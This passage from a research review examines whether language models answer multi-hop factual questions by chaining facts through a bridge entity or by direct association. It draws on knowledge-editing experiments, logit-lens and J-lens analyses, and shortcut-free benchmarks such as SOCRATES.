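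In Llama 2, then, other wrong answers seem to have replaced most of the original answers that disappeared. Erasure could have this effect even if no shortcut existed, because the erased neurons are the ones that made the original answer more likely, and they might do so whether the model reached it directly or through the bridge entity.

### Other reasons for an old answer

In the Twitter question, the old answer can persist without any shortcut. The edit changed the citizenship of Jack Dorsey, whom the dataset lists as Twitter's CEO, from the United States to Latvia. This fact is the second hop, whereas the edited fact in the Olympics example is the first. If the model identifies Dorsey and then looks up his citizenship in a later layer that the edit didn't reach, it will answer "United States" even though it took both hops.

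An old answer can also persist when the edit changes the first hop. The edited model might output "France" when asked for the host country, while its middle layers still represent the host as Japan. It would then derive Asia from Japan, again in two hops.

These explanations make different predictions:

| | Direct link from head to answer | Old copy of the fact in later layers | Old bridge entity in the middle layers |
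|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that leave the old answer in place | Edits to either hop | Early-layer edits to the second hop | Edits to the first hop that act too late |
| Pairs that rarely co-occur | Old answer should be rare | Old answer can persist | Old answer can persist |
| What should produce the new answer | Weakening the direct link | Editing later layers as well | Replacing the hidden state that represents the bridge entity |

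*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* tests the second-copy explanation in GPT-J. If a prompt names Spain and asks for its capital, the model retrieves the capital mainly in early layers. If the prompt instead refers to "the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship", the model has to identify Spain first, and it retrieves the capital in later layers. Changing the capital from Madrid to Hartford in the early layers therefore changes the model's answer to the direct question, but the model still answers "Madrid" to the question about Picasso.

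When the researchers edited the first hop of two-hop questions in early layers, the model gave the correct new answer 64.3% of the time, compared with 2.9% when they edited the second hop. If the model linked the question's starting entity directly to the answer, bypassing both hops, there would be no reason to expect such a difference.

They also looked at longer chains in which the edited fact comes late. The original model gave the old answer to 44.3% of these questions, and the edited model still gave it to 41.9%. Editing later layers as well reduced the share of old answers to 24.3% and raised the share of correct new answers from 6.5% to 33.4%. The additional edit used two-hop prompts, which might have taught the model the new chain directly. But the same prompts brought no improvement when used to edit early layers instead, so the location of the edit evidently matters.

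*ACE* (2025) likewise argues that earlier editing methods failed because they overlooked deeper layers in both GPT-J and the newer Qwen3-8B. It adds that the relevant layers vary by subject area.

One way to reach every copy is to write the new fact into many layers. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* reports that editing six layers of GPT-J, instead of layer 5 alone, raised accuracy from 3.9% to 39.8% on questions where the edited fact is the second hop. Part of this gain may be spurious, because the new entity in a second-hop edit is also the final answer, so a model that produces it indiscriminately will score well. After the six edits, the model kept the right answer for similar but unedited facts only 17% of the time, compared with 76% after the single edit.

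*CaKE* (Yao, Fang et al., 2025) compared ROME with WISE, a method that acts on later layers. With ROME, Llama 3 8B answered 16.7% of questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop and 7.8% when it was the second. With WISE, it answered 49.9% and 67.4% correctly. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. A shortcut may still account for some of the old answers, but it doesn't explain why the best place to edit depends on the hop.

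### Editing the first hop

Some old answers persist after an edit to the first hop, and a missed second copy can't explain those. MEND is a likely cause. It changes only the last three layers, so a new host country would appear after the model has probably finished looking up the continent.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* studies a similar problem in models that learned new facts through fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). It uses 213 questions that require a newly taught fact, then an unedited one. Fine-tuned models stated the new facts almost perfectly but answered only about 30% of these questions correctly. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden state at the bridge position was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 38% of the questions tested. Replacing that state with the one the model forms when it reads the new entity's name raised accuracy from 21–28% to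 35–55%, depending on the model and the editing method. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one never gave accuracy above 20%.

If these models had relied entirely on links from head to answer, replacing the bridge entity should have made little difference. The second hop evidently still worked but had the wrong input. The experiment used different editing methods from Ju and colleagues', so it doesn't show how many of their old answers arose this way. It does show that a model can pass every single-hop check while still using the old bridge entity. Ju and colleagues' percentages therefore don't measure how often models skip the bridge entity, because they may include old answers that the model reached in two hops, and they omit any shortcuts that the edit overrode.

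Yao and colleagues then tested the questions on which a shortcut seemed most likely, which were those the model still answers correctly when the prompt leaves out the first relation. An example is a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. The researchers edited the first fact, for instance so that a landmark was in a different country, and then asked the full question. A model that relied only on a direct link between the starting entity and the answer should have kept its old answer, but Llama 3 8B gave the answer that followed from the new fact in about 65% of cases.

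The model is unlikely to have learned a link between the Eiffel Tower and the capital of some other country, so it probably reached the new answer through the new bridge entity. Yao and colleagues suggest that models sometimes fill in a missing relation. If so, a correct answer to a shortened question doesn't prove the model took a shortcut.

Shortcuts may still be important despite the 65% figure, which comes from one model and one editing method, AlphaEdit, which writes new facts into early layers. The same model, edited the same way, answered only about 10% of MQuAKE questions correctly, perhaps because many of those have longer chains or edits to later hops. An edit may also be strong enough to override a shortcut the model used before, so the experiment shows that the model can use the bridge entity on these questions, but not that it did so before the edit. The remaining 35% could reflect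 shortcuts or failed edits.

Results from Yao and colleagues' own editing method show how overall accuracy can be misleading. The method fine-tunes a model on invented tasks that require the new fact. One task states which page of a book mentions Japan and asks for the page that mentions a certain person's new country of citizenship. Llama 3 8B scored 57.3% on MQuAKE with this method, compared with 27.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. But on the 213 questions in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, which require the model to use the new fact to retrieve another one, the method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Its advantage came from questions whose answers already appeared in the method's training text.

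### Evidence from unedited models

Editing disturbs a model, but *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) studies unedited models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. It identifies crucial neurons much as Ju and colleagues did, using two-hop questions whose separate facts the models know. The neurons for each fact were 8% to 13% less active in the two-hop question than when the researchers asked for that fact directly. The paper interprets this as a sign of shortcuts, but a model may recall a fact more weakly when the prompt doesn't name the entity the fact is about.

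The researchers then set the neurons for both facts to zero, which made 64% to 92% of the previously correct answers wrong. Zeroing the same number of random neurons made only 4% to 26% wrong. The neurons for the second fact favour the answer itself, so they might matter whether or not the model works out the intermediate step. The neurons for the first fact are more informative because they favour the bridge entity. Zeroing these alone made 32% to 38% of the correct answers wrong. That is not far above the 26% for random neurons in Llama 2, but it is well above the 4% in Llama 3. Many correct answers therefore seem to depend on recalling the first fact, at least in Llama 3.

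Yao and colleagues found a similar dependence when they replaced the bridge entity at the end of the prompt. For a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they would replace France with China and check whether the answer changed to the renminbi. These swaps worked in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B.

After removing cases that looked like shortcuts, they also examined questions that the models got wrong despite knowing both facts. For second-hop facts that a model never used successfully in any two-hop question, they could detect the bridge entity at the end of the prompt less than 20% of the time. For correctly answered questions, they could detect it 53% to 68% of the time.

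Direct associations can interfere with an answer that the model has already worked out. Yao and colleagues, for example, asked a model which country the creator of *Hamlet* was a citizen of. The correct answer, England, appeared around layer 27, but the model then answered "Denmark", the country it associates with Hamlet.

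## The case that models use both routes

The *Hamlet* answer and the two paths in the Dallas graph both suggest that a model can use direct association alongside a route through the bridge entity. Some researchers conclude that neither resolving the hops in order nor recalling the answer directly describes language models in general. A model might do one on some questions and the other on others, or it might do both on the same question, with its answer depending on how much each route contributes.

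### The same form of task, with and without a visible bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for both routes across 18 kinds of task. They write each task as g(f(x)), where f is the first hop and g is the second. In one task, x is a film, f gives its director, and g gives the director's year of birth. Some tasks involve no facts about people or places, such as finding the opposite of an English word and translating it into Spanish, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

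A prompt like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" names both relations, which may lead a model to take two steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore left the relations out. They showed the model ten inputs with their answers, such as ten films each paired with a year, and then gave it a new input without its answer.

They applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B at every layer, from the tokens of the new input up to the point where the model answers. For each example, they recorded how prominent the intermediate value z ever became:

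score = max over layers of 1/rank(z)

A score of 1 means z was the lens's top word at some layer, 0.5 means its best rank was second, and 0.1 means its best rank was tenth. The analysis included only examples where the model got both the separate hops and the combined task right.

In the antonym task, a model has to get from "bogus" to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". In nearly every example, the English antonym became prominent in the middle layers and then gave way to the Spanish word. In the film task, a model has to get from *Cape Fear* to Martin Scorsese and then to 1942, but the lens showed almost no sign of the director before the year appeared. Adding 10 and doubling also left a different trace from adding 100 and doubling, even though the two tasks differ only in a number.

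Of all the examples, 82% scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Khandelwal and Pavlick call this a two-peaked distribution and found similar figures, from 77% to 85%, in four other models. The figure is less striking than it sounds, because scores in between cover only third to tenth place in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. The contrast between tasks is more informative. The same model almost always shows the intermediate value on one task and almost never on another, although it answers correctly in both cases.

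The model's accuracy on a task was only weakly related to the visibility of the intermediate value, with an r² of 0.22 across tasks. (r² is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.) If the ordered route were the reliable one, the model should do better on tasks where that value is visible. In the other four models, r² ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. The intermediate value was also often visible when the model answered incorrectly.

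Models fail these tasks often, whichever route they take. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the compositionality gap on four of the tasks, with 100 examples each:

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

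Larger models had smaller gaps, but the gains diminished with size, and the gap did not shrink at all between Llama 3 70B and the instruction-tuned 405B version. The two reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so their lower gaps are not evidence of what a model can do in a single forward pass. Part of the gap may also come from the prompts. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. Some of the original failures probably occurred because the model could not work out the task from ten examples.

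### Why a model might skip the director but not the antonym

Khandelwal and Pavlick's explanation is geometric. A model has a list of numbers for each token it can read and another for each token it can write, and we can think of each list as the coordinates of a point. In some tasks, a single fixed shift takes every input close to its answer:

output point of g(f(x)) ≈ input point of x + b

where b is the same for every x. Mathematicians call such a shift a translation. It is as if every film on a map lay the same distance and direction from its director's year of birth. A model could then get from film to year by applying the shift, and would have no need to find the director.

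Khandelwal and Pavlick estimated the shift b from 100 examples of each task and measured how well it worked on the rest. The trace of the intermediate value was weaker in tasks that the shift fitted better, with an r² of 0.65 in Llama 3 3B and an average of 0.66 across five models. They suggest that models learn during training to treat some compositions as single relations, and work through the hops for the rest. This resembles Ju and colleagues' suspicion that models store whole chains, but here the fit of the shift also gives a way to tell which chains are stored.

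The correlation is strong but is based on only 12 tasks, because Llama 3 3B solved too few examples in the other six for analysis. It fell to 0.30 when Khandelwal and Pavlick replaced the logit lens with a form of Patchscopes. They think the logit lens may be better suited to finding these intermediate values, but the correlation may also depend on the tool.

The kind of answer could also explain part of this result. When Khandelwal and Pavlick tested each hop separately, how well a shift fitted the second hop also predicted the trace (r² of 0.51), but how well it fitted the first hop did not (0.02). Both measures that predict the trace involve shifts that end at the final answer. If birth years lie close together among the output points, one shift could land near all of them without encoding anything about particular films. Llama 3 also splits a year such as 1942 into "194" and "2", and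 the analysis covers only the first token. A film's title alone might suggest the decade, and the director might matter only for the last digit, which comes from another forward pass.

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether the visible intermediate values affect the answer. They took a hidden state from a run in which the model was turning one word into its German antonym and inserted it into a run in which the model was turning a different word into its Spanish antonym. If the state held the first word's antonym, the Spanish translation of that antonym should have become more likely. On their measure, that translation rose by 0.20 while the original answer fell by 0.95, so the inserted state removed the old answer much more effectively than it supplied the new one. The effects were smaller for questions about the companies behind products, but they were larger where the intermediate value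 had been visible than where it had not. This suggests that the model reaches its answers differently when the intermediate value is visible than when it is not, at least on those tasks.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

Longer chains allow a different test. If a model resolves the hops in order, each bridge entity should become readable at an earlier layer than anything the model derives from it. Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes to check this in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions of two to four hops. The table covers questions for which the model correctly answered both the whole chain and every single hop. It compares two averages: the layer at which the first bridge entity became readable at the end of the head entity, and the layer at which the answer became readable at the last token.

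| Model and chain | First bridge | Answer | First bridge, filtered | Answer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two hops | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J, three hops | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 5.4 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer became readable in an earlier layer than the first of the three bridge entities. This is the clearest case of what Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. A process that works out each step in strict order can't explain it. In GPT-J, the answer became readable after the first bridge entity for every number of hops, although only 42 four-hop questions qualified.

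Liu and colleagues state that they found no inversion on two-hop questions. That is true on average, but some individual two-hop questions did show it. In Llama 3, the answer appeared strictly before the first bridge in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. These percentages cover only the questions on which Patchscopes could find both entities (258 of the 609 two-hop questions and 116 of the 275 four-hop ones).

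Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce almost random descriptions when it reads early layers, and that these may name a common country or city that happens to be in the chain. For each question, the filtered columns keep only the tenth of the descriptions that most resemble it. Another filter applied the same cut across the whole dataset. With that filter, the four-hop averages in Llama 3 were 5.9 for the first bridge and 5.8 for the answer, so the inversion almost disappeared. Patchscopes can also add information while describing a hidden state, so some of these early answers may not have been in the hidden states.

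### Recalling broadly, then selecting

To explain the inversion, Liu and colleagues propose that a model first recalls many facts at once and then selects among them. In the early layers, the components that process each position separately recall facts that the text so far makes likely, including facts that belong to later hops. Attention in the deeper layers then extracts the fact that answers the question. Recall happens across layers at one position, as in the ordered account, but also across positions in the sentence. For example, words such as "capital" and "country" can make certain answers more likely at the last token before the model has identified any country.

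They write the probability of an answer as a sum over routes:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question)

The two main routes in the sum are following the hops in order and recalling the answer directly. On this account, the apparent ordered circuit in two-hop questions is only the most probable route, and a shortcut happens when direct recall determines the answer.

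Liu and colleagues tested whether the early signal at the last token affects the answer. They added random noise to the head entity in a question, ran the model on it, then copied one internal state at a time from that run into a normal run. In GPT-J, replacing early states at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than replacing states at the head entity did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the early states at the last tokens mattered much less than those at the head entity.

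This fits their suggestion that weaker models rely more on direct recall, but it fits less well with the inversion. In Llama 3, the answer to four-hop questions appears before the first bridge, yet the model makes little use of this early signal. GPT-J relies on early states at the last tokens but does not show the same inversion. An answer that is readable early may therefore be a by-product of association and have little effect on what the model writes. Liu and colleagues compare the signal to intuition but acknowledge that this is still a hypothesis.

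Liu and colleagues also use this account to explain why models fail when they know every hop. In failed cases, entities from later hops were less readable in the early layers, especially at the last token, which they take as a sign of too little recall. In deeper layers, the answer often failed to stand out from the bridge entities, which they take as a failure of extraction. They think back-patching, which copies a late state into an early layer, helps because it supplies later-hop facts that the early layers failed to recall. Biran and colleagues think it helps because it gives the model time to finish the second hop. Both explanations predict that back-patching should help, so its success doesn't show which is right. Liu and colleagues' explanation of the failures also comes from comparing right and wrong answers. Weak recall may cause the failures, but it may equally reflect questions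 that are harder for some other reason.

Even a model that can take several internal steps before it writes an answer may not form a full chain that researchers can read. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies CODI, which can take such steps in its hidden states. On arithmetic with two or three hops, the expected intermediate values appeared. With four or more, only the last one or two were reliably readable, and the final number in the problem reached the answer by a separate path.

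### Several candidates at once

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, suggest that a model can take two steps without narrowing the possible bridge entities to one. They asked Llama 2 13B for the first letter of the colour of a common banana. In the middle layers, the scores for several colours, including yellow, brown and green, rose together. In later layers, the scores for letters rose instead, and the first letters of the highest-scoring colours tended to score highest.

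They measured this on 6,547 two-hop questions about the countries where celebrities were born, such as the country's capital or calling code. For each question, they collected the logit-lens scores of 117 countries at a middle layer in a list a₁, and the scores of all possible answers at the last layer in a list a₂. They then tested whether a single table of weights Q could turn one into the other:

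a₂ ≈ Q a₁

Q depends on what the question asks about the country but not on the celebrity. Shalev and colleagues tested Q on questions they had not used to fit it. From about two-thirds of the way through the models, the country scores explained, on average, more than half of the variance in the final answer scores. For the first digit of calling codes in Llama 2 13B, they explained 86%. On average, the country scores in the middle layers predicted the final answers better than the answer scores at the same layers did.

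The relationship also held, more weakly, for 100 invented people. A model can't know where an invented person was born, but the country scores still accounted for more than 30% of the variance, with no refitting. One reading is that the name suggests several countries and the model then applies the second hop to all of them in parallel. The model would still be taking the steps in order, but with several candidate bridge entities instead of one. A low score for the correct bridge entity might then mean that it is one of several candidates, not that the model skipped the step.

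Shalev and colleagues didn't change any of the scores to test the effect, and they acknowledge that their analysis does not show direct causality. They argue that the matching order of countries and answers would be hard to explain if the two were independent. But a shared cause could also produce that match. For example, an Italian-sounding name might raise the scores of both Italy and Rome by direct association, without the model using Italy to reach Rome. Their method also can't handle categories without clear single tokens, such as years, so it can't settle what happens in Khandelwal and Pavlick's film task.

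### A missing signal and an unused one

The evidence that models skip the director in the film task is that the logit lens did not find one. A newer tool suggests that this kind of evidence is unreliable. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It corrects for the fact that a model may represent the same concept differently at different layers:

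p = softmax(W norm(J h))

Here h and W mean the same as in the logit lens, and norm rescales the numbers as the model does before its output. The new term, J, is a separate table of numbers for each layer. It records how a small change at that layer affects the model's final hidden states at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 passages of text. If J left h unchanged, the result would be the logit lens. On one multi-hop prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but produced only fragments of words in the earlier layers.

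Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a model with 34 layers, using questions like the one about Dallas. In the US questions, the J-lens typically placed the state among its top five words at the city's name from layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. For cities in other countries, the layers were 15 and 24. Researchers who relied on the logit lens could easily conclude that the model takes the first hop later than it does.

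Even the better lens can mislead about which route the model takes. At the last token, the state appeared before its capital in 92% of the US questions, as we would expect if the model took the two hops in order. In the questions about other countries, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases, which looks like direct recall from city to capital. But when Zahedi and colleagues replaced the country at the city's name with another, the model gave the new country's capital in 98% of cases, compared with 92% for the equivalent test on the US questions. Replacing the city in the same way worked less often, in 85% and 65% of cases respectively, although direct recall should depend most on the city.

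Most of the questions that looked like shortcuts therefore had a working route through the country. As with the Dallas swaps, this does not prove that the model was using that route before the swap, especially since the new country was added at four times the strength of the old one. The experiment also covered only questions that the model had answered correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick's film task needs the same kind of test. If replacing Scorsese with another director changed the answer to that director's year of birth, the missing trace would be better explained by the limits of the logit lens than by the model skipping that step.

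Lenses can also find a bridge entity that the model isn't using. In the Dallas question, Texas was readable at the last token of the prompt from layer 23. Replacing it there led the model to the new state's capital in at most 8% of cases across the US questions, and in the Dallas example the model answered "California". The model used the copy at the city's name. This is another reason to treat the order in which names appear at the last token as only a rough guide.

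The same information can be necessary for one task and irrelevant to another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whatever they asked it to do. When they replaced it with "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

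### Predicting the route

The claim that models use both routes is hard to disprove but explains little by itself. It is consistent with finding the intermediate answer inside the model, with not finding it, and with the model still giving its old answer after an edit. To explain more than the simpler accounts do, it has to predict which route a model will take on a given question before anyone examines the model's internals.

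Gurnee and colleagues distinguish broadly between flexible reasoning, which needs the concepts the J-lens reveals, and automatic processing, which does not. When they removed the ten most active of these concepts at each position across a wide band of layers, accuracy on 50 two-hop prompts fell to almost zero, but accuracy on multiple-choice and sentiment tasks barely fell. If the model had been able to recall many of the two-hop answers directly, it should still have answered more of those prompts correctly. However, performance on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, also fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, so the procedure may damage the recall of facts more generally. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest defining automatic processing as processing that does not depend on these concepts, which means a researcher would have to run the experiment to find out whether a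 task is automatic.

Other proposals let researchers predict in advance which route a model will take. Liu and colleagues expect direct recall to matter more in weaker models and longer chains. Ju and colleagues expect it where the head entity and the answer often appear together in training text, and Khandelwal and Pavlick expect it where a single shift connects them. These predictions could conflict when a question asks for the year a film's director was born. The film's title and that year probably don't appear together often, so on the co-occurrence account a model should go through the director, while on the geometric account it should recall the year directly. Researchers could pick tasks on which the accounts conflict and then replace the bridge entity. A swap at normal strength should change the answer to match the new entity if the model works through the hops, and leave it mostly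 unchanged if the model recalls the answer directly.

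## How often models combine facts they know when shortcuts are excluded

A model can get some multi-hop questions right by association and others by combining facts, and its overall score doesn't separate the two. Researchers can better estimate how often it combines facts by asking only questions on which association shouldn't help. The best-known early test was meant to do this, but it still allowed many shortcuts.

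### The celebrity questions

Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They tested GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models from 2020, on their set of two-hop questions, Compositional Celebrities. Most of the questions ask for a fact about the country where a celebrity was born, such as its capital or calling code. The 6,547 questions that Shalev and colleagues used to compare country scores with answer scores come from this set.

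The questions were meant to combine facts that are each well known but seldom mentioned together. Many web pages say that Frida Kahlo was born in Mexico, and many give Mexico's calling code, but hardly anyone writes about the calling code of Kahlo's birthplace. A model that gets such a question right has presumably combined the facts itself.

According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), Press and colleagues found that larger GPT-3 models improved faster on single-hop questions than on questions that combine the hops, so the gap between the two did not shrink. The survey concludes that more powerful models recall more facts but are no better at combining them.

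That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. The gap is the share of questions a model fails to answer among those whose hops it knows, and a larger model knows the hops for more questions. Suppose a small model knows both hops for 200 questions and answers 120 of the combined ones, while a large model knows both hops for 600 and answers 360. The gap is 40% in each case. But the extra 400 questions probably involve less famous people, and the large model might do much better than the small one on the original 200. A fairer comparison would use only the questions whose hops both models know. Shortcuts could bias the comparison in the larger model's favor, since it may remember more direct links between celebrities and answers. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap narrows with size in newer model families, although they used different tasks.

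Press and colleagues also proposed a remedy called self-ask prompting. The model writes a follow-up question, such as which country Kahlo was born in, answers it, and repeats this until it can answer the original question. A search engine can answer the follow-up questions instead. The survey reports that self-ask scored a few percentage points higher than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on three multi-hop benchmarks.

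Like any chain of thought, self-ask does not change what a model can do in a single forward pass. It also does not always help much. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tests problems that need one step of common sense and one of arithmetic. Across 16 models, the average gap was 27% with self-ask and 29% with an ordinary chain of thought. The models could write out both steps, so these failures must have some cause other than having too few layers for the second step.

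### Celebrities and answers in the same text

Whether the celebrity questions test what Press and colleagues intended depends on the text models were trained on. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) checked the questions against a public corpus of training text and found that the celebrity and the answer appeared together in that one corpus for 85.3% of them. The paper, first released in November 2024, is a follow-up to the 2024 study of Llama 2 by much the same group.

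Kahlo was born in Mexico City, so almost any biography of her puts her name near that of Mexico's capital. A model could learn to associate the two without working out which country the question is about, even if nobody has ever asked the question.

Like Ju and colleagues' Wikipedia counts, the 85.3% figure shows an opportunity for shortcuts, not how many questions GPT-3 answered by association. One shared document may be too little to create a usable link. Still, correct answers on these questions are poor evidence that a model combined the facts. Wrong answers are more informative, because if a model knows both hops, has probably seen the celebrity and the answer together, and still answers wrongly, then neither combining the facts nor the shortcut has worked. The real gap in GPT-3's ability to combine facts may therefore have been wider than the measured one.

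### How SOCRATES excludes shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES ("shortcut-free latent reasoning") to exclude two kinds of shortcut. A model may link the head entity directly to the answer because it saw them together in training, or it may ignore the head entity and guess an answer that is common for that type of question.

Their opening example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could find the answer, the United States, through the bridge entity, 1984. But its training data probably also includes many articles that mention both Johansson and the United States, so it could link the two without using the year. It could also name the country that has hosted the Summer Games most often, which would be correct here without any information about Johansson.

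To exclude the first kind of shortcut, Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed questions whose head entity and answer appeared together. To exclude the second kind, they removed any question that a model could still answer correctly from a shortened version (an ablated prompt), like those Biran and colleagues used. They also selected the relations and facts carefully and removed questions that a model could answer from a partial match, such as one that named the University of Tokyo and had the answer Tokyo. This left 7,232 questions.

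The Johansson question illustrates the problem, but these filters would almost certainly exclude it because many documents must contain both her name and "United States". A question about a little-known chemist born in 1988, when South Korea hosted the Games, could enter the dataset if the chemist's name gave no hint of South Korea and none of the 4.8 billion documents contained both names.

The remaining checks depend on the model. It first has to answer each hop separately, giving 1988 as the chemist's year of birth and South Korea as the host of the 1988 Games. If it gets either wrong, the researchers drop the question for that model and don't count it as a failure to combine facts. They then delete the information about the chemist and ask only which country hosted the Summer Olympics. If the model still answers "South Korea", it could have guessed, so they drop the question for that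 model too. If it answers "the United States", they keep the question.

The full question counts only at this point. The model succeeds if it immediately answers "South Korea" and fails if it names another country despite knowing both facts. If it writes "1988" first, the answer does not count as latent reasoning.

### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. These are the main results:

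| Questions and way of answering | Score |
|---|---|
| All questions, answered immediately, best model | 8.4% |
| All questions, answered immediately, second-best model | 7.6% |
| Country as the bridge, answered immediately, best models | Above 80% |
| Year as the bridge, answered immediately, best models | 5% |
| All questions, with a chain of thought, GPT-4o | 92.8% |

The scores for immediate answers measure latent composability. When the bridge was a country, the best of these models could combine facts without writing anything down most of the time. The overall score is only 8.4% because questions with a year as the bridge, like the one about the chemist, far outnumber those with a country.

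A rough calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the best model scores 80% on country questions and 5% on all the others, and let s be the share of country questions among those that count. Then

0.80s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.084

which gives s ≈ 0.045. Out of 1,000 questions, about 45 would have a country as the bridge and 955 would not. The model would answer about 36 of the first group correctly and 48 of the second, or 84 in total. If half the questions had a country as the bridge, the same model would score 42.5%.

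The 4.5% is an estimate rather than a count from the dataset. It treats every question without a country as a year question and assumes that one model produced all three scores. But it shows that neither 8.4% nor 42.5% is a general measure of how well a model combines facts. Each depends on how many questions of each kind the researchers included, which partly reflects which kinds survived strict filtering.

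The chain-of-thought score makes it less likely that the year questions themselves caused the failures. With roughly the mix in this calculation, GPT-4o would need to get more than 92% of the other questions right to average 92.8%, even if it answered every country question correctly. It must therefore have understood most of the year questions and known the facts they required. It could answer them when it wrote out the steps, but usually not when it had to answer at once.

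### Why years might be harder

Yang and colleagues also found that models form an internal representation of the bridge entity more often on the kinds of question where latent composability is higher. This suggests that some failures on year questions happen at the first hop. A model may give the chemist's year of birth correctly when asked directly, but not recall it when the question only mentions "the year" the chemist was born. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* similarly found that authors' names were almost never readable at the bridge position in two-hop questions.

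The comparison is only a correlation, and years may be harder to detect than countries because some models split years into several tokens. Inserting a clear representation of the right year would help show whether the first hop or the second fails.

Another possible reason is that models get much more practice during training at using a country as a bridge than at using a year. People often describe others by nationality and then discuss the country's language, capital or customs, but they less often use someone's year of birth to introduce an unrelated event.

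*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* offers some support for this idea from much smaller models. GPT-2 models with 124 million to 774 million parameters answered 93% to 94% of single-hop questions about invented people correctly, but only 1% of two-hop questions. Size made no difference. When the researchers added material about combined facts to the pretraining text, accuracy on two-hop questions about the people it covered reached 71% in one condition. Accuracy stayed at chance in every condition for people left out of that material.

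The GPT-2 experiments don't quite explain the country results, because practice with one group of people did not help those small models with another. SOCRATES excludes questions whose head and answer appear together in the documents searched, so its country questions should mostly be new to the models as complete chains. If practice explains the high scores, the larger models must have learned something general about using countries that they could apply to a new head entity.

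### What the threefold difference means

Scores were about three times as high when Yang and colleagues did not apply the shortcut controls. This difference has at least two possible causes besides shortcuts, so it does not show that about two thirds of the apparent successes were shortcuts.

The mix of questions can change a model's overall score even if its ability to combine facts stays the same. With the same rough scores as before, 80% on country questions and 5% on the rest, a model's overall score would triple from 8.4% to about 25% if the share of country questions rose from 4.5% to 27%. People and institutions often appear in the same text as facts about their countries, so a filter based on shared documents could remove country questions more often than year questions. Comparing filtered and unfiltered questions of the same type would avoid this problem.

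The other reason is that the filter may remove easy questions that a model answers by combining facts. Entities that share a document with the answer tend to be better known, so a model has seen them more often and may recall facts about them more strongly. That should help it combine two facts as well as use a shortcut. For example, a model might work out which country hosted the Games in Johansson's birth year by first recalling that she was born in 1984, but the filter would still remove the question because she and the United States appear together so often.

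The questions that remain may therefore be unusually hard. A model can correctly answer a direct question about the chemist's year of birth but still recall the year too weakly to use in a second hop. Writing the year down solves this, because a written "1988" is equally clear however weakly the model recalled it. The SOCRATES score better estimates how often models combine facts about obscure entities than how often they do so on the questions people usually ask.

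### Combined answers that appear during training

Yang and colleagues could check for shortcuts more directly in OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers published its training text and saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, from different stages of training. The researchers could examine the text this model was trained on and use the checkpoints to track when it learned each fact and when it began to answer the combined question.

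In some cases, OLMo first learned both single-hop facts and only later answered the combined question correctly, even though the head entity and the answer had never appeared together in its training text. A direct link between the two would not easily explain these cases, because the model had no text from which to learn one.

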